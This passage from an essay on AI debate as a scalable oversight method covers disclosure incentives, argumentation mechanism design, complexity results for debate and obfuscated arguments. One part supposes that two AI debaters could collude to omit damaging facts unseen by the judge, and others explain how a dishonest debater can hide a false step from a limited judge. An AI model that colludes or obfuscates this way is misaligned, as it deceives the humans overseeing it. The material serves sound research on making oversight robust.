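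| Both debaters show one report at the same time | 5 (on average) |
| One debater shows a report, then the other replies with one | 3 |

Suppose Paul is the only speaker. If he wins by showing any two favourable reports, he wins wrongly in all ten combinations in which he has exactly two. The judge makes fewer mistakes by requiring that both come from reports 1, 2 and 3, or that both come from 4 and 5. If Paul has at least three favourable reports, two of them must be in the same group, so he always wins when he should. He wins wrongly in only four combinations, when his two favourable reports are 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, or 4 and 5.

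If the debaters each show one report simultaneously, the judge can arrange the reports in a circle and let Olga win if hers is next to Paul's. If Paul has three in a row, he shows the middle one and wins. If only reports 1 and 2 favour him, Olga should show 5 against his 1 and 3 against his 2, but she has to guess which he will choose. Ten combinations depend on a guess like this, and the wrong side wins half the time, so the judge makes five mistakes on average.

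**Sequential.** If Olga can see Paul's report before she replies, she does not have to guess. One of the best rules is this:

| Paul shows report | Olga wins only if she replies with report |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Paul wins wrongly if the only reports that favour him are 1 and 2, or 3 and 4. In the first case, he shows report 1 and Olga cannot answer with report 2, because it also favours him. He loses wrongly if only 1, 3 and 5 favour him, because Olga can answer 1 with 2, and 3 or 5 with 4. The rule gives the right verdict in the other 29 combinations.

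A judge who only counted arguments would do far worse. Unless all five reports favour the same side, each debater shows one report and the count is tied. The judge would have to guess in 30 of the 32 combinations and would get 15 wrong on average.

### Why the force of a reply depends on what it answers

Under the best rule, the judge also learns from the replies that Olga does not make, so some replies are better than others even though the reports are independent and equally important. Suppose Paul shows report 1 and Olga answers with report 3. She would have won with report 2, so the judge concludes that report 2 favours Paul. Paul now has two reports to Olga's one and needs only one of the remaining two, so the chance that he is right is 75%. If Olga answers with report 2 instead, the chance that Paul is right is only 20%, since he would have opened with a different report if he had a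 winning one.

Strangely, under this rule Olga cannot successfully answer report 1 with report 3, or report 3 with report 1, whichever Paul shows. Neither report is simply stronger than the other. The right-hand column of the table has only eight entries, but there are ten pairs of reports, so some pairs must have no successful reply in either direction. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule for their example has this property.

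Glazer and Rubinstein also found signs that people think this way. They asked students in Tel Aviv to imagine a debate about whether education has improved in most of the world's capitals. The other side has just proved that it has got worse in Bangkok. The student can prove that it has improved in Manila, Cairo, Brussels or Mexico City, but has time for only one. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. When Amsterdam replaced Bangkok, 78% of a second group chose Brussels. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that an audience takes a reply about a distant city as an admission that education got worse in the nearer one.

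A rule based on this intuition leads to more mistakes than letting one debater speak alone. If the judge requires a debater to answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with another from outside the Far East, the judge makes seven mistakes in 32 cases. The debaters' expectations matter too. If they expect the judge to follow the rule in the table, the judge has no reason to deviate from it. But another stable pattern, in which each debater works through the reports in numerical order, also produces seven mistakes.

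All these rules restrict the debaters to proving points in their own favour. Glazer and Rubinstein note that the mistakes disappear if one debater can make claims without proving them. Paul names three reports that he says favour him, and Olga wins if and only if she can show that one of them does not. She cannot refute him if he has three such reports, but if he has fewer, any list of three includes at least one that she can use. The judge is therefore always right and looks at no more than one report. As in the rust example, an unproved claim becomes informative once an adversary has the means and the motive to refute it.

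### When it pays to hide an argument

Rahwan and Larson (2008), in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, study a similar question for argumentation frameworks in which several agents each hold some of the arguments. The agents simultaneously submit whichever arguments they choose, and the judge computes the grounded extension. A verifier catches invented arguments, so an agent can cheat only by hiding some of its own.

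The Tweety example shows why an agent might hide an argument. In the chain D → C → B → A, suppose one agent holds both A, the argument that Tweety flies, and D, the technician's test, and wants the judge to accept A. The grounded extension is {B, D} with the test and {A, C} without it, so the agent gets A accepted by hiding the test. *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, by Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, contains an abstract example with the same graph.

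One argument indirectly defeats another if a path with an odd number of arrows leads from the first to the second. D indirectly defeats A, which is three arrows away. Rahwan and Larson assume that each agent wants the judge to accept as many of its arguments as possible. They prove that no agent can ever gain by hiding arguments if and only if no agent holds an argument that directly or indirectly defeats another of its own. The path may run through other agents' arguments, as it does here, so an agent whose arguments look consistent may still gain by hiding some of them.

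In the later paper, each agent cares about only one argument, which is more realistic for a debate. An agent never gains by hiding anything if none of its own arguments directly or indirectly defeats the one it cares about. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For instance, if the agent in the example also had irrefutable proof that the observer had invented his report, A would be accepted anyway, and the agent could safely disclose the technician's test.

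For agents that can also invent arguments, Rahwan and colleagues add the condition that no argument an agent lacks may directly or indirectly defend the one it cares about. Hardly any interesting dispute meets this condition, since a debater can nearly always think of a false statement that would help. Pan, Larson and Rahwan study the same questions for preferred extensions in *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics*.

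These theorems require that honesty be an agent's best policy whatever the others do, so they amount, roughly, to the claim that people disclose everything when they have nothing damaging to disclose. Milgrom and Roberts's argument assumes less because it relies on the other side to disclose what an agent hides. If the agent who submitted the report of a penguin also had the technician's test, that agent would disclose it, and its opponent would gain nothing by hiding it.

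### Choosing what to say

A debater who is willing to hide evidence sometimes cannot easily tell what to hide. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which a prosecutor says that the police found the accused's ID card near the scene of a murder. The accused replies that someone had stolen it. When the prosecutor says that nobody else was near the scene, the accused says that he was at a certain facility at the time. But nobody can enter that facility without an ID card, so his alibi contradicts his story about the theft. The prosecutor could not have made this argument until the accused supplied a premise for it.

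Saying less can therefore be better, as Paul found when he cited a crash study that also listed his model among the cars most likely to roll over. But no simple policy, such as disclosing as little as possible, always works. If Olga can prove that the car's airbag once had a fault, Paul may need to mention both the airbag and a receipt for its repair, especially if he will not get another turn.

With 20 private pieces of information, a debater has more than a million possible combinations to disclose. Governatori and colleagues prove that deciding whether any combination makes the debater's claim follow is NP-complete, although one can check a given combination quickly. Governatori, Maher and Olivieri (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation*, outline a proof that turns a list of clauses into a dispute:

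1. For each statement in the list, such as y, the debater privately holds a reason for y and a reason for not-y. If she discloses both, they cancel out.
2. Everyone knows that a clause is met if one of its parts holds, and that the debater's claim follows if every clause is met.
3. Choosing which reasons to disclose is therefore the same as choosing which statements are true. She has a winning move if and only if some choice meets every clause.

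The first three demands from the earlier puzzle are that y or z is true, that y is true or z is false, and that y is false or z is true. To win, the debater must disclose her reasons for y and z and hide her reasons for not-y and not-z. If we add the fourth demand, that y or z is false, she cannot win. The 2021 survey shows that the same problem is NP-complete when the grounded extension is used to determine the outcome.

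The difficulty comes from the freedom to hold things back. If both sides disclosed everything, nobody would have to choose a combination, and the judge could compute the grounded extension in polynomial time. An honest debater can lose because she did not find the right selection, but a dishonest one may also fail to find the selection that would mislead the judge. (Debaters with limited computing power face other problems, which a later section describes.)

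### When both sides know the fact

If both debaters know a fact and can prove it, the one who benefits from it will normally present it. Debate works best in this situation, which would often arise between two copies of the same AI model because they have largely the same knowledge.

Debate cannot settle some questions even when both debaters know the answer. If they give conflicting accounts of an unrecorded conversation, the judge learns as little about what was said as about the covered coin in Irving and colleagues' example.

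Both debaters may also be defending wrong answers. In the debate about vacations, Alice argued for Alaska and Bob for Bali. If the traveller cannot afford either trip, both agents may know it, but neither can win by saying so. A debate over which of two plans is better therefore does not settle whether either is good. One remedy is to debate a single claim and its denial, such as "the traveller can afford Bali", so that the truth always helps one side.

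The debaters' interests may be less opposed than the rules suggest. Governatori and colleagues consider a case in which the accused bribes the prosecutor's representative to leave out the claim that nobody else was near the scene. The accused would then not have to give his alibi, and his lie about the ID card would go undetected. Two AI agents that had learned to cooperate could leave out damaging facts in the same way, and the debate would look ordinary to the judge.

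### When only one side knows it

A debater who alone knows a fact will disclose it if it helps their case. If it hurts their case, the judge has to rely on inference from the debater's silence, which is weaker evidence when the silence may have an innocent explanation.

In the mechanic's report example, unravelling can stop if half of all sellers have no report and the buyer cannot tell which. Sellers with a 3, 4 or 5 show their reports, while those with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, along with everyone who has no report. The average silent seller's car is then worth about $2,570. This is less than $3,000, so silence still lowers the price the buyer will pay. But a seller with the worst possible score gets about $1,570 more than his car is worth by staying silent, so he has no reason to show his report.

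Glazer and Rubinstein describe a 1994 model by the economist Hyun Song Shin in which each side may or may not have evidence. In its equilibrium, each side discloses only good news, and the judge never learns the rest.

The procedure that made no mistakes can also fail when one debater lacks some of the evidence. Suppose that only two of the five reports favour Paul and that Olga is missing one report, chosen at random. Paul lists his two favourable reports and falsely adds one of the other three. If he does not know which report Olga is missing, there is a 20% chance that she cannot refute the false item. If he does know, he can add the missing report whenever it is one of the three against him, which raises his chance of winning to 60%.

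Debate cannot settle questions that depend on hidden evidence unless the other side gets access to it. In many legal systems, courts order the parties to exchange documents before a trial. Similarly, a company that wants to release an AI system could give a critic its test results and access to the system. The judge would not need to study any of this, since the critic has a reason to bring up whatever matters.

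### When neither side knows it

Rewarding debaters for winning can't make them disclose a fact that none of them knows. In the original dispute about Tweety, neither player knew that the technician had written down the wrong serial number. Milgrom and Roberts's argument shows only that the decision is right given what the parties collectively know.

A judge's suspicion can do harm when a debater may have no evidence to disclose. A buyer who is sure that every seller has an inspection report will offer $1,000 to any seller who doesn't show one, even an honest seller whose $5,000 car was never inspected. Similarly, a judge who assumes that a company must have tested for a danger will treat its silence as proof of a bad result. If the company ran no test, the judge can learn something about its diligence from its silence, but nothing about the danger.

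Debaters may investigate a question if the answer is likely to help them and doesn't take too much money or effort to get. But a company that expects a bad result, and knows that critics would get hold of it, may prefer not to run a test. Putting the burden of proof on the company counters this incentive, but the question remains open until the company runs the test.

The questions left open here include what an unperformed experiment would show, what happened when nobody was watching, and how a system will behave in conditions unlike any observed so far. Debaters can argue about the probabilities, and an informed judge may form a better estimate from their arguments. But if the known evidence fits both answers equally well, even the best debate cannot show the judge which is true.

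A fact may also be unknown only because nobody has worked it out. Two debaters may have the complete text of a program and still not know whether it ever divides by zero, although the text and the rules of the programming language determine the answer. They can settle the question without new evidence if they have enough computation to find the answer and a way to convince a judge who could not have done the computation alone.

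## What a weak judge can decide when debaters have unlimited computing power

Suppose the debaters disputing whether a program ever divides by zero can run it for as long as they like, but the judge can follow only a short calculation. Complexity theorists have worked out which questions such a judge can decide if both debaters have unlimited computing power and never make a bad move.

### Kinds of question

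A complexity class is a set of questions that a computer can answer within some limit on time, memory or another resource. The limit is usually polynomial, which means it grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. NP contains those where a "yes" comes with a solution that is quick to check. PSPACE contains those that a computer can answer with polynomial memory, however long it takes. A computer can reuse its memory, so it can try exponentially many possibilities one after another. PSPACE therefore includes all of NP, along with questions for which nobody knows a short proof, such as whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Most theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than P, but nobody has proved it.

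Irving and colleagues matched these classes to debates of different lengths.

| What the judge hears | Form of the question | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Does this pass a quick check? | P | Does this choice of true and false satisfy the list? |
| One move | Is there a move that passes the check? | NP | Does any choice satisfy the list? |
| A move and a reply | Is there a move that passes the check for every reply? | Σ₂P, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy | Is there a preferred extension without this argument? |
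| A number of moves that grows with the question | Is there a move such that for every reply there is a move such that... | PSPACE | Can the first player force a win in turn-limited Go? |

On the question about preferred extensions, the proponent presents an admissible set that leaves out the argument, and the opponent wins by producing a larger one. Having an opponent therefore means the judge does not have to search for the larger set.

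### A debate about a formula

Logicians call "there is" and "for every" quantifiers. A small formula can contain three of them, as in "there is a value of x such that, for every value of y, there is a value of z that meets certain conditions."

- x or y is true.
- y or z is true.
- y or z is false.

To debate the formula, the proponent chooses a truth value for x, the opponent chooses one for y, and the proponent chooses one for z. The judge then checks whether all three demands hold. The proponent can always win by making x true and then giving z the opposite value from y. Since she has a winning strategy, the formula is true.

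The order of the moves matters. If the proponent had to choose z before the opponent chose y, the opponent could set y equal to z, and one of the last two demands would fail. So the claim that some x and z work for every y is false, even though the judge checks the same demands.

A judge could easily check all eight combinations of values here. With 100 statements there would be more than 10³⁰ combinations, but the debate would take only 100 moves and the judge would check just one of them.

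### Why debate reaches PSPACE and stops there

Counting is a more natural example, which Irving and colleagues also use. Alice claims that there are 7 primes from 1 to 16, when there are 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to split her claim into two halves, and Bob challenges one of them.

| Alice's claim | How she divides it | What Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|
| 7 primes from 1 to 16 | 4 from 1 to 8, and 3 from 9 to 16 | 9 to 16 |
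| 3 primes from 9 to 16 | 1 from 9 to 12, and 2 from 13 to 16 | 13 to 16 |
| 2 primes from 13 to 16 | 1 from 13 to 14, and 1 from 15 to 16 | 15 to 16 |
| 1 prime from 15 to 16 | 15 is prime, and 16 is not | 15 |

The judge checks Alice's additions, notices that 15 is 3 × 5, and rules for Bob. Alice could choose where to put the error but could not avoid making one, because correct counts for the two halves of a range cannot add up to a wrong total. Counting the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰ would take the debaters 100 rounds, and the judge would still test only one number.

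The same method works for any computation that fits in a limited memory. Suppose a program uses 50 bits of memory, including those that track its place in the program. The memory has 2⁵⁰ possible states, or about a quadrillion. A program that returned to an earlier state would loop forever, so one that stops must do so within about a quadrillion steps. Alice claims that it stops with the answer "yes". She writes down what the memory contains halfway through, Bob chooses the half he says is wrong, and they continue with that half. After about 50 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks.

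If Alice's claim is true, she can write down the correct states, and Bob has no error to find. If it is false, at least one of the two halves is wrong whatever she writes, so Bob can always trace the error to a single step. When the memory is polynomial in the length of the question, so is the number of rounds. Debate can therefore decide every question in PSPACE, including whether a program with limited memory ever divides by zero.

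Under these rules, debate cannot decide anything outside PSPACE. A single computer could explore the whole tree of possible debates by following one branch to its end, applying the judge's rule, then going back to the last move and trying an alternative. It needs to remember only the current branch and a short note about each move on it, so it can find which side has a winning strategy using polynomial memory, though this might take exponential time. Irving and colleagues stated in a 2018 theorem about AI debate that debate can decide every problem in PSPACE. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, credits the full result, that debate can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, to work that Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer published in 1976 and 1981.

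Such a debate has *verification completeness*, meaning an honest debater with a true claim can win against any opponent, and *verification soundness*, meaning an honest opponent can defeat any false claim. Unlike dialogue soundness and dialogue fairness, these properties concern whether the result of a debate matches the truth.

### How this differs from an argument game

In the grounded game, too, the proponent has a winning strategy if and only if her claim passes the test, but careless play can give the wrong result. For example, in the debate about the formula, a proponent with a true claim would lose if she made x false, because the opponent would then make y false.

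The two games differ mainly in how a play ends. In the grounded game, nobody checks the last argument against anything outside the framework, so the technician's test won the dispute about Tweety just because nobody answered it. In the debate about primes, a fixed arithmetic rule decides the last step, so a winning strategy shows that the claim is true, and there are no ties.

If the rule is completely precise, the judge doesn't need a second debater. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a judge who asks random questions can check a single untrusted debater's answer to any question in PSPACE. But this method requires a mathematical definition of the task, and in AI safety the final check may be a human opinion, which one can ask for but cannot write out as a formula. Brown-Cohen and colleagues noted in 2023 that the main theorems about checking a single debater are false in that setting, but that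 a judge can still check competing debaters. In the halving method, for instance, the judge only has to give an opinion on the final step.

### Cross-examination

If a computation is short enough to write out, Alice writes down every step, Bob points to one he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. The debaters do not need to halve the computation repeatedly. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) call this cross-examination in *Debate is efficient with your time*.

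Irving and colleagues had earlier imagined a similar dispute about a proof thousands of pages long. The critic has to name the *first* mistake. By doing so she accepts every step before it, so she cannot reject one of those steps later if her objection fails.

Suppose Alice claims that the nine bits 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 1 contain an even number of 1s, when they contain five. Everyone agrees on a circuit of eight gates that computes the answer. Each gate takes two bits and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. The first gate takes the first two bits, and each later gate takes the previous gate's output and the next bit. Each output is therefore 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd, and 0 if it is even.

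| Gate | Inputs | Correct value | What Alice writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bits 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Gate 1 and bit 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Gate 2 and bit 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Gate 3 and bit 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Gate 4 and bit 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | Gate 5 and bit 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | Gate 6 and bit 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | Gate 7 and bit 9 | 1 | 0 |

Bob points to gate 5. The judge reads six bits. Three identify which of the eight gates he means, and the other three are Alice's value for gate 4 (1), bit 6 of the question (0), and Alice's value for gate 5 (0). Exactly one input is 1, so gate 5 should give 1 rather than 0, and Bob wins.

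Bob has to point to gate 5 to win. Alice's last three values are also wrong, but they follow from the error there. If he pointed to gate 8, the judge would see that it correctly turns two 1s into 0, and Alice would win. If she had filled in the table correctly, the value at gate 8 would have contradicted her claim, and Bob could have won by pointing to it. If the number of 1s really were even, an honest Alice would have no errors in her table and would win wherever Bob pointed.

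### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the *debate query complexity* of a question as the smallest number of bits, from the question and the debate combined, that a judge must read to decide it correctly. If a circuit with *s* gates can answer the question, cross-examination lets the judge decide correctly after reading at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits. That is at most 23 bits for a million gates and 43 for a trillion.

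The number of bits the judge must read also has a lower limit, which is log(*n*) when the answer depends on all *n* bits of a question. Suppose the judge reads three bits and chooses each one based on the bits before it. The first is always in the same place, the second can be in two places and the third in four, so the judge can reach only seven places in all. The answer to the example depends on all nine bits, so the judge must read at least four.

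A judge can decide every question in PSPACE by reading a number of bits proportional to log(*n*). After an ordinary debate, the judge does a polynomial-time calculation to decide who won. Here, Alice writes out that calculation instead, and Bob points to one step for the judge to check. For example, a judge of a Go game would not have to count the score.

Strictly, the theorem concerns the class PSPACE/poly, which also allows a fixed piece of advice for each length of question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log(*n*) can decide exactly the questions in this class. Such a judge can decide no other questions because the debate can always be cut to polynomial length. A judge who reads so few bits can reach only polynomially many places in the transcript, so the debaters can skip every round that the judge could never read.

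For a question of *n* = 1,000,000 bits, the limit is 23 queries if the circuit has about *n* gates and 63 if it has *n*³. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of around 20 however complex the problem, which is too optimistic as a general guarantee, though even 63 bits is very little. These counts also leave out the work of understanding the circuit, since the judge has to know what gate 5 is supposed to do before checking it.

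An older result lets the judge read even less of the debate. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, imagine a voter who has time to hear only a few bits of a debate between two candidates. If the candidates encode their statements in the right way, the voter can decide any question in PSPACE, with a small chance of error, from a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the debate is. This does not contradict the lower limit of log(*n*), because the voter can also read the whole question, and those bits are not counted.

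A different form of cross-examination goes beyond PSPACE. According to the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano showed that it can reach NEXP, the class of questions for which a "yes" may require an exponentially long proof. The difficulty with such long proofs is that a debater cannot write down everything she means, so she can change her story when challenged. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes up to 14, with 4 "between 1 and 7" and 3 "between 7 and 14". There are really 6. Whichever half Bob challenges, she says that it includes the number 7. Under Barnes and Christiano's rule, Bob can ask a copy of Alice who has not seen his challenge whether "between 7 and 14" includes 7. She must then either commit herself or risk contradicting her copy. (Asking for definitions would be enough here, but a long proof may contain too many ambiguities to clear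 up in the debate.)

### What the theorems assume

The theorems assume that the judge is always right about the last step. A single exception can let a false claim win. Suppose the judge thinks that 91 is prime, although it is 7 × 13. Alice claims that there are 32 primes up to 128, when there are 31. At each round she gives the correct number for the half without 91 and one too many for the half with it. Bob can find no other error, so after seven rounds they reach 91 and the judge rules for Alice. She can win with this false total every time, even though the judge is wrong about only one number in 128. A later section describes what can be done about judges who make mistakes.

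People may also struggle to judge the last step because they do not understand its terms. In the dispute about the long proof, a judge who knows no category theory might have to decide whether a statement about "free functors" follows from three others that both debaters accept. Irving and colleagues think someone with basic mathematical knowledge could do this in a simple case. They leave open whether people can do it reliably, and whether a debater could slip in a flawed step that looks logical.

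The question must also have a definite answer. Every quantified formula is either true or false, but no rule determines whether Nixon was a pacifist. Randomness causes a related problem. If Alice describes a simulation of 100 coin tosses in which every toss comes up heads, the sequence is extremely unlikely, but Bob cannot point to an impossible step. The halving method therefore works only when each step determines the next. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed protocols that can handle randomness.

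Some questions have a definite answer but take too long to debate. Irving and colleagues suggest that a debater should be able to win by showing that a question is of this kind. If Alice says that a game cannot be decided within 100 moves, she plays to delay the result and Bob plays to win quickly. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her. Otherwise she has justified her claim of ignorance, which is a better outcome than declaring whoever was ahead the winner.

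Finally, the debaters must be able to find the best moves. With unlimited computing power, they can search the whole tree. A computer that checked a billion combinations per second would need about 40 trillion years to search the tree for a formula with 100 statements. Real debaters must therefore rely on shortcuts, and an honest one may fail to find an error that she knows must exist. The next section explains how a dishonest debater can exploit this with an obfuscated argument.

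### Is the AI's advantage really computation?

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, question whether these theorems model the right kind of superiority. They argue that an AI's advantage over people is likely to come less from computation than from knowing facts about the universe that people have not learned. They appeal to the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that an ordinary or quantum computer can efficiently simulate any physical machine. If so, even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of NP-complete problems, let alone the hardest cases of PSPACE problems. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, appears to solve an intractable problem probably because it has learned something about the proteins found in nature.

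Irving and colleagues would accept part of this, since they call their complexity results analogies and do not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. But debate can be useful without such extreme abilities. A human judge could not trace a program that runs for a quadrillion steps, but a large computer may be able to run it, and the halving method works just as well on it.

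It matters more whether the judge can check what the AI has learned. AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, and what it learned follows from the rules, so two copies can test a claim about a move by playing the game to the end in front of a novice. AlphaFold, by contrast, learned partly from measurements of real proteins. If two copies disagree about the shape of a new protein, both may be unable to derive the answer from anything the judge accepts.

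They could still debate the evidence behind a prediction. Suppose Alice claims that a certain pattern held in 9,000 of 10,000 measured proteins. She can divide the total as she did with the primes, and within 14 rounds the judge has to look up only one protein. This settles how often the pattern held among the measured proteins, but the debaters may have to measure the new protein to find out whether it holds there too.

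Lechner and colleagues also point out that a winning strategy may exist even if no one can find it. In their model, the debaters do not know in advance which arguments the judge will accept and must learn this from the verdicts. The PSPACE theorem does not cover this problem because it assumes that the debaters know the judge's rule from the start.

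## What changes when debaters have limited computing power

When Alice gave the wrong number of primes, Bob could trace her mistake through successive halves of the range because he knew the correct count for each. A debater with unlimited computing power can always do this, but one with limited computing power may be able to prove a claim false without knowing which step in the argument for it is wrong.

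### An error that nobody can find

Suppose Alice claims that 8,633 is prime. Bob can refute her without knowing any factors. If an odd number *p* is prime, dividing 2^(*p* − 1) by *p* leaves a remainder of 1. For 8,633 the remainder is 7,020, so the number is not prime. The calculation takes fewer than 20 multiplications, but it gives no hint of what the factors are.

The rules require Alice to divide her claim, so she says that 8,633 has no factor from 2 to 47 and none from 48 to 92. (A number that is not prime has a factor no larger than its square root, which here is just under 93.) One of these statements must be false, but Bob's test does not show which, so he has to guess or look for a factor.

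If Alice claims that 8,633 is prime, Bob can soon refute her by finding that it is 89 × 97. He can't do the same for RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that Barnes and Christiano use as an example in *Debate update* (2020). A computer can quickly show that RSA-2048 is not prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. If Alice claims that it is prime, she can keep dividing the possible factors into smaller ranges, and Bob has to guess which range contains one. The judge then checks a single range, which almost certainly contains no factor, so Alice almost certainly wins even though both debaters know her claim is false.

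This is an *obfuscated argument*, a false argument split into steps so that neither side can find the faulty one with a feasible amount of computation. Irving and colleagues had hypothesized that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Here Alice can produce the lie in seconds, but Bob may need more than a lifetime to produce the only refutation the rules allow.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would cause trouble in practice, because Bob might convince the judge that finding a number's factors is much harder than testing whether it is prime. They were more worried by what happened in debates between people.

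### Debates about physics

Barnes and Christiano had human debaters argue about physics problems, including ones about icebergs and a ball on a string. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they could not work out the answers themselves. At first, dishonest debaters won by dodging questions or changing what they claimed to have meant. Barnes and Christiano addressed this by adding a fixed structure and cross-examination. They had no remedy for obfuscated arguments, and as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they had studied.

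Barnes and Christiano also give a general method. Let F be a false claim. Alice picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false. She then claims that A is true, and that if A is true, so is F. Exactly one of these claims is false: the first if A is false, and the second if A is true. Nobody can tell which one to challenge without knowing whether A is true. Barnes and Christiano show how to divide each claim again so that exactly one of four is false, then one of eight, and so on. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and Bob has about a 0.1% chance of finding the false one by picking at random.

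An honest argument can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of honest arguments about their physics problems. With less than half of the tree filled in, there were already about 30 statements, many of which could invalidate the conclusion if wrong. The debaters' confidence in any one statement differed only slightly, at most about 100% against 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a statement to side with the honest debater.

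The judge sees a long argument that one debater says probably has no error and the other says probably has one somewhere. Every step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, but almost every step of an obfuscated argument is correct too.

Asking an honest debater to explain how she knows the answer may not avoid this problem. A physicist, for example, may rely on an intuition built up over years that she cannot justify to a layperson. She then has to construct a step-by-step argument that does not follow her own thinking, and she may be no better than anyone else at finding a mistake in it. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident of far more things than they can prove to a layperson with 90% confidence in a reasonable time.

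They conclude that a judge can rely on an argument only if a random search would find a flaw in it, either because the argument is short or because it stays correct unless many of its steps are wrong. Debaters limited to polynomial time can therefore establish only claims in the complexity class MA, where a debater can write out a complete proof and the judge can check it using random choices. This falls well short of PSPACE, the class originally hoped for. The earlier result that a judge needs to read only a few dozen bits also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a similar result holds for limited ones.

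### Writing out the whole argument

The most direct solution is to make Alice write everything down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this approach in doubly-efficient debate, so called because neither the honest debater nor the judge has to do an unreasonable amount of work. The 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the simplest version. As in the cross-examination in the previous section, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks it. Here, the judge asks for at most one human judgement to do so.

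The post's example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The review must leave out any study with clear methodological flaws. Only a person can say what counts as a clear flaw, so Alice predicts what a person would say about each study. Bob reads her predictions, and if he thinks one is wrong, the judge asks a person about that study alone.

Bob can do his part with limited computing power because the steps are simple and few enough to check one by one. An honest debater needs only slightly more computation than solving the problem takes, and the number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. Both hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

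Alice can no longer defend the claim that RSA-2048 is prime, because she would have to write out a search for factors with more steps than there are atoms in the universe. Bob can write out his test in a few thousand multiplications.

The method also works if people disagree. Suppose 70% of experts would say a study is flawed. Alice states this percentage instead of answering yes or no, and the debaters jointly generate a random number to decide which answer to use. If Bob thinks the percentage is wrong, the judge asks several experts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked their main theorem about such cases with Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

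But Alice must be able to write out the whole argument in steps that a person can check. If an AI system reaches an answer in 1,000 steps, and each takes another 1,000 steps to justify to a person, the full argument has a million steps. If those steps also need 1,000 steps each, it has a billion, and writing it out may take far more computation than the answer is worth.

Alice could save work by writing only her own 1,000 steps at first. Bob would pick one, she would write the 1,000 steps that justify it, and Bob would pick one of those. With three levels, she would write 3,000 steps instead of a billion. But Bob would have to choose among steps that neither debater may be able to check, so obfuscated arguments would work again.

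The 2024 post considers letting Bob test whether Alice is bluffing. If she says that she can tell which ranges contain a factor of RSA-2048, Bob multiplies two large primes of his own choosing and asks a fresh copy of her about the product. He knows the factors and she does not, so he can catch her if she pretends to know. This works only if Bob can make up problems that he knows the answers to and that look just like the ones in the debate. The post gives an example from cryptography in which making up such a problem is as hard as solving one.

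### Giving probabilities instead of finding the error

If Bob can't say where the error is, he can still estimate how likely it is to be in each place. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) built a protocol around this idea in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator.

1. Bob states how likely it is that Alice's claim is true.
2. Alice divides the claim into sub-claims.
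3. Bob states how likely each sub-claim is to be true. His numbers may depend on one another. For example, he may say that if the first is true, the second must be false.
4. Alice picks a sub-claim for which she thinks Bob's number is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for that sub-claim, and after a fixed number of rounds a person judges the last one.

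Alice scores points by correctly saying whether Bob's estimates are too high or too low. Suppose Bob says that a claim is 90% likely to be true, but his numbers for its sub-claims imply only 60%. Alice gains in proportion to the gap of 30 percentage points if she said that 90% was too high, and loses the same amount if she said it was too low. In the last round, the gap is between Bob's number and the human judgement. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

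Suppose Alice supports a false claim with 100 sub-claims, all of which would have to be true. Exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob says that the claim is certainly false, that exactly one sub-claim is false, and that each is 99% likely to be true. Whichever sub-claim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error shrinks to about a hundredth of a percentage point. Alice gains almost nothing by obfuscating, even though Bob never finds the false sub-claim.

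Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about the protocol.

**Completeness**

If Alice's claim is true, and she can divide it in a stable way and knows the answer to every sub-claim, she can secure a certain minimum reward however much computing power Bob has.

**Soundness.** Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob with comparable computing power can keep her from gaining much by lying, so her average reward depends on how often her answers are correct.

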